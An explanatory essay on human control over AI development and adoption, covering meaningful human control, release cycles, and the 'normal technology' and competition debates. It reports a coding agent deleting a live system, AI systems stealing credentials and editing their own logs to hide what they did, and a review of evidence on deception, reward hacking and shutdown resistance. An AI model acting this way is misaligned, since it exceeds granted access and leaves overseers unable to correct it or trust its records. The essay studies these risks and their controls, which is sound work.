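# Who directs AI: human control over its development and adoption as new models keep arriving

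## What it means to direct AI, and what each new model changes

Artificial intelligence (AI) models are computer programs that learn from large amounts of data and can answer questions, write software, analyze images and do much other work that used to need a person. Researchers call the most capable general-purpose models at any given time frontier models, and the companies that train them, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, frontier companies. Many of these models now work as AI agents, which use tools such as a web browser or a code editor to carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human input. New frontier models arrive every few weeks. Because each can change what AI does, what it costs and who adopts it, people have to ask again whether humans are in charge of AI, and which humans.

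The question of who directs AI combines three questions. The first is about a single AI system, such as a model that a bank uses to assess loan applications. Does it do what the people responsible for it want, and can they correct it if not? The second is who controls development, meaning how fast AI capabilities grow and what companies build them for. The third is who controls the adoption of AI by people and organizations. It is possible to have one of these kinds of control without another. A company may have a model that follows every instruction and still believe that it cannot postpone the next one, because a rival would not wait. A small country may have no say in how anyone builds frontier models but complete say over whether its schools use them.

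### What counts as control

For all three questions, control means the ability to decide what happens, notice when something else happens, and stop or reverse it in time. Deciding what happens can mean direction-setting, which is choosing the goals to pursue, or authorization, which is approving a consequential step such as starting a large training run or releasing a model. The same executives often do both, but a board that approves the only plan it was given authorizes without setting a direction.

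The words "in time" matter because AI agents act fast. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a December 2025 incident at the cloud computing company Amazon Web Services. A coding agent assigned to fix a routine bug deleted and rebuilt the live system as the most efficient solution, and the service went down for 13 hours. People had set the task, and the damage was reversible, but they seem to have had no chance to step in before the deletion.

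Suppose a reviewer at a software firm has to approve every change an AI agent proposes, and approves all of them. The firm can truthfully say that a human signs off on everything, but the reviewer has control only if they would have caught a bad change. If they would have, the perfect approval rate only means that the agent's work was good. If they wouldn't have, they can still formally refuse a change but no longer notice when they should. The firm could test this by slipping in a few faulty changes. Bollinger and colleagues, who interviewed 14 specialists in security, intelligence and AI safety, think that review tends to decay this way. As agents prove useful, people check the output less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and hand over decisions they never meant to give up. This is expert judgment, not a measurement of how often it happens.

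A manager whose company runs its customer service on an AI tool faces a different difficulty. The manager chose the tool, reads the complaints and could switch it off this afternoon. But the company has let its call-center staff go, its competitors set their prices on the assumption that they will use AI, and switching the tool off would lose the business. The manager technically has all three abilities in the definition, yet it would be odd to call this manager free to stop. The manager has a good deal of control over the tool as a single system, and can correct it or change its instructions, but has very little control over adoption. The company is in a state of dependence, which means relying on a system that one could no longer give up, replace or check without serious loss. The ability to stop therefore comes in degrees, and any account of who is in charge should include what would be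 lost by using it.

### Meaningful human control

Diplomats and campaigners debating autonomous weapons faced the reviewer's problem years ago. Many of them agreed that humans must keep "meaningful human control" over the use of lethal force, and so remain morally responsible for it, but they had no detailed account of what the phrase meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to provide one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They first argue that being "in the loop" is not enough, because a person can be present and do no more than press a button by reflex when a light comes on. Making a real causal difference is not enough either, if the person cannot judge what the system is capable of.

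Their own account adapts a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, a person is responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this process to include machines and arrive at two conditions they call tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system's behavior varies with the relevant human reasons and with the facts those reasons bear on. The test, taken from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, is whether the system would have behaved differently, and in the right way, if the reasons or facts had been different. One system that fails this test is an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies and appeared to do it without error. It relied on snow in the background, because most of the wolf photographs had snow and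 the husky photographs did not, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Its good results were therefore not evidence of tracking, just as a spotless approval record is not evidence that anyone reviewed what was approved.

Tracing means that we can follow an outcome back to at least one person involved in the system's design or use who understands what the system can do and can fairly answer for it. A drunk driver cannot properly control the car at the moment of the crash, but is responsible because of the earlier choice to drink. Pilots are a closer parallel. In a split-second emergency, they defer to a modern aircraft's collision-avoidance system, so their responsibility lies largely in checking beforehand that the cockpit will allow the right action. If the pilot did check, but an engineer or inspector failed at their own task, responsibility shifts to that engineer or inspector.

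Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that the reasons be human but do not say whose they must be. Designers, programmers, legislators and policy-makers all qualify, and they accept that a system may be under meaningful human control even if it sometimes does not respond to its operator, or serves bad ends. A model that served its maker's interests against those of its customers could therefore count as under meaningful human control. The account covers control of a single system and leaves open who directs development and adoption. It also grew out of cases such as weapons and aircraft, which stay the same for years once people have learned how they work. An AI vendor may replace a model after two months. People then have to rebuild the understanding on which tracing depends, and for a while nobody may have it.

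### Who decides at each stage of the release cycle

A frontier model's release cycle includes training, use inside the company, testing, public release, updates and retirement. More people have a say as the cycle goes on, but the decisions they can influence get smaller.

Executives authorize the training run, and investors fund it. The five largest US technology firms spent $400 billion on capital expenditure in 2025, according to the OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*. Researchers choose the methods, now with some help from AI. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra, but had developed some of the ideas behind its successor in conversation with the company's coding agent.

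The company then uses the model before anyone outside can. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes engineers using the new model before its release for software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Executives and staff decide on such uses without customers' involvement.

During testing, outsiders may examine a company's AI work, largely on terms the company sets. METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, assessed in October 2026 how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose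 that material had been redacted. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that companies still decide whether to grant such access, while audit requirements slowly take shape through state laws, White House agreements and bills in Congress. This matters for control because access to evidence determines who can notice problems. At present, a few people inside the company see all of the evidence, and the company decides what everyone else can see.

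Executives choose a model's release date, price, safeguards and buyers. Anthropic sells one underlying model as two products. Claude Fable 5.2 has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while Claude Mythos 5.2 is available only to organizations that apply and pass verification. Regulators can overrule a release. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, notes that Anthropic had to pull earlier Fable and Mythos models because of US government directives. This took the released models off the market for a time, but they still existed, and newer versions followed.

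Business customers decide which model to buy and which tasks to give it, and individual users decide what to ask and whether to check the answer. The company that develops the models influences these choices, for instance by recommending one model for everyday work and another for hard problems. It also decides when to update or retire a model, and customers who built on the old version have to switch by the retirement date. Customers can decline to use a model, but no single customer can stop a company from training one.

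### What changes overnight

With a new model, abilities change first, and some change more than others. Newsbricks' *Claude Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2 Launches With Major AI Upgrade* reports that from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, the score rose from 32.4% to 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark, and from 27.6% to 64.9% on RoboDojo Sim, a robotics benchmark. A manufacturer that had tried Fable 5.1 on robot control and found it not good enough would have had to repeat its evaluation with Fable 5.2.

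New models change in behavior as well as ability. Anthropic's testers found that the new version communicates more clearly, and it produces text up to 30% faster. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra follows users' templates more closely and needs fewer tokens (the fragments of text companies use to measure and bill usage) for demanding tasks. Even if these changes are improvements, a firm that has built a procedure around a model's old behavior still has to check that the procedure works with the new one.

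Price can matter more than either, because it determines who can afford a given use. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra's token prices 20% below those of GPT-6 Astra, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Anthropic had cut its own prices to the same figures eight days earlier. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional work, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points above its predecessor at less than a third of the cost. But the OECD points out that agents use far more tokens per task than simple question-and-answer does, so the effective cost of using AI may rise even as the listed price falls.

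Anthropic and OpenAI also changed their safeguards that November, which would have affected their customers differently. Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer unnecessary safety blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI tightened its safeguards against misuse for hacking and warned that this might limit some legitimate security testing and searches for software flaws, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reports. A security team could therefore lose some of its usual methods because of an update it had no say in.

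A test result describes one version of a model under one set of safeguards, so it may not hold when either changes. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model, so a finding about what that model knows applies to both, but a finding about what Fable refuses to do does not show what Mythos will refuse. Fewer findings carry over from one version to the next, and the finding that a model *cannot* do something is probably the first to become outdated. Even a new test can miss problems that start after deployment. Bollinger and colleagues argue that most safety work examines models in the laboratory before they are deployed, but trouble can start later, when a model is connected to old software that nobody tested it with and run by operators who do not fully understand it.

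### How fast the models turn over

The OECD counted 9 developers of language models for reasoning, coding and similar tasks in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. Over those 27 months, the number of active text models rose from 22 to 453, a net gain of about 16 a month. Most of these are not frontier models, but the number of developers offering the best performance available at some price level rose from two to eight in three years, and developers stay in that group for only a few months. A quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80%.

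Individual companies release models at the same pace. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its successor followed on November 17 (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, and eight days later OpenAI announced a higher score on Agents' Last Exam at 5% of the cost, though Fable's results in that comparison leave out nine tasks that used a fallback model. These intervals are short compared with the time that careful outside scrutiny takes. METR's four researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic on their October assessment, and GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's latest Astra model for no longer than that.

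The best-known measure of growth in AI ability is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that an AI agent is expected to complete with a given reliability, such as half the time. It measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the agent runs. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated in November that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

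Individual horizon estimates are imprecise. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, described a release that doubled the previous leader's estimated horizon within two months, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects more fundamentally that benchmarks favor tidy tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, while real work is messier. The company data Naam draws on lend this objection some support. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents had a 46% success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In OpenAI's daily work, then, the task length at which agents succeed half the time seems closer to three hours than to 27. These two figures are not strictly comparable, because OpenAI's researchers choose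 which tasks to delegate and their choices have shifted over time. But the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks had doubled from 23% in March. Naam has a good case that the benchmark overstates how much people can delegate to an agent today, but a weaker case against the view that new models can take on noticeably more every few months.

### Four answers

People who accept most of these facts still disagree about who directs AI. Some think people do, because executives, engineers, officials and customers make every important choice and could choose differently. Others think competition does, because anyone who chose to go slower would lose their place to someone who did not. A third view is that a few companies direct AI, and that governments, customers and the public adapt to what those companies decide. A fourth is that control is gradually passing to AI systems, without any takeover,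 as they do more of the work and make more of the decisions that used to give people influence.

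## The view that people still direct AI

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the best-known case that people still direct AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute published their essay *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025, and they have since extended the argument in other essays and talks. The word "normal" is slightly misleading, because they compare AI to electricity and expect it to change most work over several decades. They argue that people can and should manage AI as they have managed other powerful general-purpose technologies. They reject technological determinism, the view that human choices barely alter the course of technology. The essay is part forecast and part advice, and some objections apply to only one of these.

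### Why slow uptake leaves time to respond

Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI progress into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns methods into products, such as coding agents. Diffusion spreads those products through society, which often requires firms to reorganize and legislators to change laws. They think benefits and harms come mainly from using AI, so a laboratory breakthrough changes little until products and habits change too.

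People who hold this view cite electricity as their main precedent. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric power. The larger gains took about 40 years because owners had to rearrange whole factories around the production line and change how they hired and trained people, and a better generator would not have spared them that work.

Safety concerns slow adoption further, because complex models are hard to check. Epic, a health software company, sold a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been detecting cases that doctors had already diagnosed.

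Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, adds unreliability to the causes of delay. A benchmark score of 70% can describe an agent that completes the same 70% of tasks every time, or one that has a 30% chance of failing at any task. A firm can give the first agent the tasks it is good at, but someone has to check the second agent's work on almost any task that matters. Narayanan's team measured models that three frontier companies had released over about two years and found that accuracy rose steeply, while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

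Companies can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) point out in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that people who have access to a model don't necessarily use it. Nearly a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the long process between an invention and its effects gives individuals, companies and governments many chances to intervene. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a market plunge in which automated trading probably played a part, new curbs included circuit breakers that automatically halt trading. Those rules came after the crash, though, and having time to respond helps most when the first accidents are survivable.

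### Capability and power

In the second part of their argument, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what an AI system can do from its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. People who fear losing control usually reason that more capable systems will gain more power, and that more powerful systems will escape control. Those who worry about superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, tend to think nobody can stop such systems from gaining power. They put their hopes in alignment, which means making a system pursue the goals its developers intend. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they would rather keep AI systems from gaining power.

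Suppose a model could manage drug orders better than a hospital's pharmacists. It would have no power over the orders until the hospital connected it to the ordering system, and even then the hospital could let it draft orders but not place them. Greater capability alone would not give a model more access.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI alone will far outperform people who use AI. They argue that humans today are much more powerful than their ancestors because of knowledge and tools, with hardly any change in biology, and that AI is one more tool. They consider chess an exception because fast calculation decides it, and they expect few such gaps in most other work. As tests of this view, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, a co-author of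 the rapid-progress scenario *AI 2027*, objected that there is no reason evolution would have made humans anywhere near the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they never based human ability on biology, and that better data, training and AI tools would raise human performance too.

The distinction between capability and power is weakest where a capability lets an AI system gain power nobody granted it. Piper (2026) notes in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* that current AI systems have stolen user credentials and edited their own logs to hide what they did, sometimes without being asked. An agent that can steal a password can exceed its permissions. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that this is a reason to secure the systems around the agent, as companies already do against human intruders. That seems like good advice, but it means that keeping power from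 a capable system takes continual work, which gets harder as models get better at hacking.

### Ordinary controls instead of drastic ones

How would people keep hold of that power in practice? Narayanan and Kapoor think the debate fixes too much on two extremes. One is alignment, which leaves safety decisions to the AI system itself. The other is human approval of every action, which they expect to turn into rubber-stamping or to lose out to faster, less careful rivals. They prefer methods from safety engineering and computer security:

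- audits before and during use, with monitoring that alerts a person when behavior changes
- fail-safes that put a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and circuit breakers that stop it at a set threshold
- "least privilege," which gives a system only the access its task requires
- designs that make actions reversible

Least privilege would probably have prevented the Amazon Web Services outage, because an agent sent to fix a routine bug did not need permission to delete the live system.

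They also treat deception by AI systems as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI to detect deception. They expect people to trust a system with major tasks only after it has done well on minor ones, so a system that takes orders too literally should fail early. Market forces should help, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. In self-driving cars, the cautious company Waymo came out ahead, while Cruise lost its license and Uber had to sell its unit. They admit that markets did much less for safety in social media, where harms are hard to trace to a particular feed.

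Kapoor and Narayanan would place control as low as possible in the chain, more with the organizations and individuals who use AI than with governments or model developers. They therefore oppose nonproliferation, meaning attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few actors. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) defines a government measure as extraordinary if it restricts activity before anyone has shown harm, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Nuclear nonproliferation was enforceable to a degree because weapons need enriched uranium. AI has no such bottleneck, and they estimate that models anyone can use are at most a few months behind the frontier. Restrictions would have to keep tightening to maintain even that lead.

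Their alternative is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover. Examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals and power grids find flaws in their software. But they concede that an attacker does not have to wait for organizations to adopt AI, and that governments have invested too little in resilience. These concessions weaken the case considerably. Slow adoption gives more time to prevent accidents at firms that are still learning to use AI, but it helps much less against a criminal with a new model, and governments have not made good use of the time they had.

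### How strong is the evidence for loss of control?

Ordinary measures would look inadequate if there were good evidence that AI systems can already evade human control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, an October review by Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), examined the evidence. It took eight properties from published threat models that could help an AI system escape its developers' control, then assessed 19 experimental studies of those properties.

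Three of the researchers independently rated each study on three kinds of validity and settled differences by majority vote. Construct validity is whether the study measured the intended property, such as deception, rather than something else, such as memorized text. Content validity is whether it covered the whole property, and external validity is whether the result would hold outside the experiment. A study could score "reasonable," "caution" or "insufficient" on each. A single "insufficient" made its finding "speculative." Mostly "caution" scores made the property "weakly plausible" or, if the study found evidence against it, "weakly implausible." A rating of "highly plausible" or "highly implausible" required a majority of "reasonable" scores. The researchers then combined the studies for each property.

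| Property | Overall judgment |
|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the training reward) | Weakly plausible |
| Agency (planning and acting independently) | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralization (learning a wrong goal that looked right in training) | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation (resisting shutdown) | Weakly plausible |
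| Autonomous replication (copying itself to other computers) | Speculative |
| Situational awareness (knowing what it is and when it is under test) | Weakly implausible |

"Weakly plausible" is a grade for the evidence and does not mean that loss of control is unlikely. Most studies found signs of the property they looked for, but in artificial settings, and none had high external validity. Strategic deception had the broadest support, although it is unclear whether the models were pursuing goals or imitating patterns that the prompts elicited. The judgment on situational awareness is the most sensitive to scoring. Stricter scoring would lower it to "highly implausible" and more generous scoring would raise it to "weakly plausible."

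The researchers chose the studies partly for their influence, which probably favored striking positive results, so a more representative set might have looked even weaker. But the review covers models only up to mid-2025, which is a long time ago given how often new models are released. It also leaves out passive loss of control, in which people hand over more and more decisions until oversight stops working.

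Uuk and colleagues still want the question studied, because loss of control could be irreversible and the evidence can be improved. They call for more realistic tests, independent evaluators and incident reporting, without taking resources from work on better-documented risks. They also warn that no responsible researcher could fully test the most dangerous properties, such as replication, under real conditions, so the evidence might stay weak even if the danger were real.

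This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's use of the word "speculative" for catastrophic misalignment. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth. The asteroid was either on course to hit or not, and further observation could settle which. They too favor research and incident reporting. But the review does not support their more confident claim, in the 2025 guide, that controlling AI without aligning it does not seem particularly hard, because weak evidence of danger does not show that the controls work.

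### Slow change can still be a break with the past

Critics have objected that the speed of a change is little guide to what kind of change it is. Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, told Narayanan that a technology on the scale of electricity still feels fairly abnormal, even if its effects take decades. A stronger form of the objection is that AI could slowly take over decisions that people made when earlier technologies spread. Factories took 40 years to adapt to electricity, but people always decided how to arrange them. A commenter in the forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* imagines chief executives deferring many decisions to AI, including high-level strategy, and thinks this could happen even with fairly narrow systems.

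Others point out that people know little about new models in advance. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) calls AI far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepts much of the economic argument but thinks AI's risks are different because models develop abilities that even their developers did not expect. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, Thompson concludes that governments may need to stop companies from selling some products.

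Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never meant "normal" to imply predictable. Cars and social media also had effects that nobody foresaw, which is why they favor resilience over prediction. Narayanan is blunter than many critics about AI running companies. He says a world in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would already be dystopian, whether or not the systems were aligned, and that preventing it will take policy and politics. This position is consistent, but it is advice rather than a forecast. If people have to fight to keep such decisions, slow diffusion does not guarantee that they will keep them.

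### When AI speeds up its own invention

A more recent objection is that AI now speeds up the first stage, invention. METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. Some skeptics think it has a different cause. *Iron Makes Iron* (Ball, 2026) cites the observation that Anthropic's spending on computing power has been growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

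Narayanan takes seriously the idea of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, but denies that it would bring superintelligence with it. Many limits lie outside the laboratory. For example, a new drug still needs clinical trials, which can take 10 to 15 years. AI research may have its own bottlenecks. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents completed all the engineering without help, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. Kapoor and Narayanan explain in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) that the agents dropped promising ideas based on poor data and finished with over half their API budget unspent. Two papers is a small sample, and the reviewers knew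 that AI had written them.

The reasoning about bottlenecks rests on Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole gets faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If half the work becomes a hundred times faster, research as a whole only doubles in speed. If 90% of the work speeds up that much, research becomes about nine times faster. The law is therefore reassuring only while people still have to do a large share of the work, and frontier companies are trying to reduce that share. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam offers a different reason for reassurance. He calculates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, but adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

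Even if all of this is right, the argument from slow diffusion is harder to apply to frontier companies. They invent the methods, build the tools and use them in their own work, and they have skilled staff and strong reasons to adapt quickly, so they avoid most of the delays that slow AI adoption in a hospital. Piper reports that OpenAI and Anthropic intend AI to do most of their AI research, with people eventually reduced to reading results and reports. Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, argues that humans must keep practical control over AI development and that law should enforce this. Narayanan and Kapoor could agree, and Narayanan already opposes automating peer review because it would give AI systems control over the direction of research. But if they do agree, their advice to worry mainly about deployment has to cover deployment inside the companies' own laboratories.

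### The 2025 forecasts so far

The economic forecast has held up best. In May 2026 Thompson, otherwise a critic, agreed that average economic growth, unemployment below 5% and rising employment even in jobs that had seemed exposed to AI were what one would expect from a normal technology. These results fit slow diffusion, but a single year could not have refuted a forecast about decades.

Some of what they wrote about invention is now out of date. The 2025 essay suggested that researchers might be slowing progress in methods by herding around popular ideas, and the guide published that September said the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. Since then, the length of the software tasks that agents can complete has been doubling every few months, and by July 2026 Narayanan was describing recursive self-improvement as achievable in the lab, at least in some sense of that loose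 term. He also now defends the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives. A footnote in the guide had already conceded that the thesis was more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happened. Still, the essay's prediction that AI research would be automated gradually, without one decisive moment, has not failed.

Companies gave AI agents access to live systems before finding out what the agents would do with it. This seems to weaken the expectation that AI would have to prove itself before anyone trusted it with anything important. Narayanan observes that many firms that rushed to automate now recognize the costs and legal liabilities, so the market is correcting the mistake, but after the damage has been done.

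The persuasion forecast is hard to score because Narayanan and Kapoor limited it to persuading people to act against their own interests, and they do not think small charitable donations count. An AI system could beat skilled humans at changing opinions or raising money without proving the forecast wrong, although this would make it harder to believe that humans are already close to the limit of persuasive ability.

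Governments have mostly not taken Kapoor and Narayanan's advice. The two found little federal action on resilience, and they criticized the US government for designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, which they regard as an example of the control over AI companies they had warned about. Such interventions support their broader view that people still direct AI, since they show that a government can overrule a frontier company when it chooses to.

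## The view that competition directs AI and no one can choose otherwise

People who think competition directs AI accept that executives and officials make decisions, but doubt that different decisions would change the outcome much. For example, a government that overrules an AI company may achieve little if a rival abroad takes the company's place.

The founders of Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate the entire economy, argue for a strong form of this view in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. Barriers can slow the stream, but it will still reach the valley floor. They claim that people discover technologies rather than design them at will, that humanity does not control its technological course, and that full automation of work is both inevitable and desirable.

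### Technologies as discoveries

Nobody could build a telescope before learning to grind lenses. Barnett and colleagues call the structure of such dependencies the tech tree, and argue that people advance through it without having designed it. Part of their evidence is that inventors often develop the same technology at about the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process that still produces the world's aluminum. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany first ran their jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. AI seems to follow the pattern too. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4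 two years later.

Barnett and colleagues also compare civilizations that had no contact. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had developed apart from Europe for over 10,000 years. Yet both societies had irrigated farmland, cities laid out on grids, the number zero, currency, hereditary nobles, tax officials and standing armies. They infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution, which different societies will find separately.

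The simultaneous inventions are good evidence that no single inventor matters much, since the world would still have had telephones if Bell had given up. They are weaker evidence about whether a whole society could refuse a technology, because Bell and Gray worked in the same country, under the same patent law and for the same customers.

In *Technocalvinism*, Drago points out that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable animals. Drago answers that people could have pushed handcarts, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs. The political theorist Langdon Winner gives a similar example from the ancient Mediterranean in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). Hero of Alexandria built a primitive steam engine and a cart that ran on wooden rails, but people used the engine as a toy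 and the cart as stage machinery.

So a society can have an idea and do little with it, which counts against the founders' claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order. But Winner adds that modern institutions adopt inventions far more readily than ancient ones did. A steam engine that lay idle for centuries is therefore poor evidence that a profitable AI method would lie idle today.

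### Attempts to hold technologies back

One objection to the founders' second claim is that people have restrained some technologies. The United States, for example, nearly stopped building nuclear power stations. Barnett and colleagues reply that this was easy because coal, gas and dams could do the same job at a similar price. They think nuclear weapons are the better test, since nothing else comes close to their power, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread.

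The founders list other failed attempts at control. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printers but did not stop Protestantism. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition and promoted a chip with a government backdoor, a policy that collapsed within five years. They conclude that people can delay or regulate a technology that offers quick, overwhelming advantages, but cannot forgo it.

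The list is selective. China kept silk-making from spreading westward for centuries, although foreigners had strong reasons to want it. In the printing, machinery and encryption cases, governments were trying to contain something that already existed and that others could copy. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that preventing an innovation is much easier than preventing its spread, because few countries have the money, skills and institutions to innovate. A limit on training larger AI models would at first bind only a handful of companies, whereas a ban on models that people have already downloaded would be more like trying to contain encryption. But other developers are only months behind the leaders, so the advantage of acting before an innovation exists is smaller for AI than for most technologies.

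### Why full automation would win

The third claim is that competition will lead people to build AI that replaces workers, even though many hope for tools that only assist them. Barnett and colleagues compare giving a human cleaner a better vacuum or a robotic arm with using a robot that cleans alone. The improved tools still require a person in every room, whereas a manufacturer can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. Barnett and colleagues expect full automation to have the same advantage in virtually every job, so they expect firms and nations that keep people in the work to fall behind.

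Drago, who also has a commercial interest as co-founder of a company that builds AI for individual users, thinks assistive AI could keep up. There are far more individuals who want help with their work than firms that want to replace workers, so makers of assistive tools can learn from more customers and improve faster. Solar panels similarly became cheap as manufacturers gained experience from making more of them. Workers who fear replacement should also be eager buyers.

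This is possible, but it has become less likely since Drago wrote in October 2025. Part of Drago's argument was that agents were still clumsy, but they can now complete much longer tasks. Drago also admits that the market depends on timing, because people who have already lost their incomes cannot buy tools to compete.

Even if replacing workers is always cheaper, full automation is inevitable only if someone is always free to try it and everyone else has to follow. The founders mostly assume these conditions in their essay rather than explain why they hold. Earlier writers on technology have explained them more fully.

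### Competition as the force behind technology

Winner's central question in 1977, quoted in The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy*, was "What governs?" instead of "Who governs?" He wanted to know whether an advanced technological society has requirements that prevail regardless of who holds office.

Scholars often use "technological determinism" to mean a claim about how technology affects society. Winner defines its strongest form as the view that a society's technical base is the fundamental condition for everything else in it, and that technical change is the most important source of social change. Karl Marx came close to this view when he wrote that the hand mill gives you a society with feudal lords and the steam mill one with industrial capitalists. The Mechanize founders are instead determinists about how technology itself develops.

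Winner finds reasons for that course in ordinary human motives. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, testified in 1954 that the hydrogen bomb had been easy to argue against while its design was poor, but that by 1951 the design was "technically so sweet" that the argument stopped. In 1974 and 1975 molecular biologists paused some of their research on DNA because it might be dangerous, then resumed it after deciding that existing safeguards were adequate. Winner takes the short pause as a sign that it is hard to hold research back. But by this account no rival forced the biologists to end it.

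People may also change their goals to suit their tools. Winner coined the term "reverse adaptation" for this, according to Mars Hill Audio's introduction to an excerpt from the book. Even without pressure from competitors, a school that bought tutoring software to improve students' writing might end up teaching whatever kind of writing the software can grade.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directed frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind in 2025, argues that military and economic competition forces societies to adopt new technologies. Historians who reject determinism often say instead that a new technology only opens a door and forces nobody through it. Dafoe developed the argument in a doctoral thesis and a 2015 paper on technological determinism, and explained it in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. In this account, most groups can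 ignore a technology when it first appears. But if one group uses it to gain wealth or military strength, the others eventually have to adopt it too or lose their resources to that group. In the long run, most of the societies that survive are ones that adopted it, whatever their members preferred.

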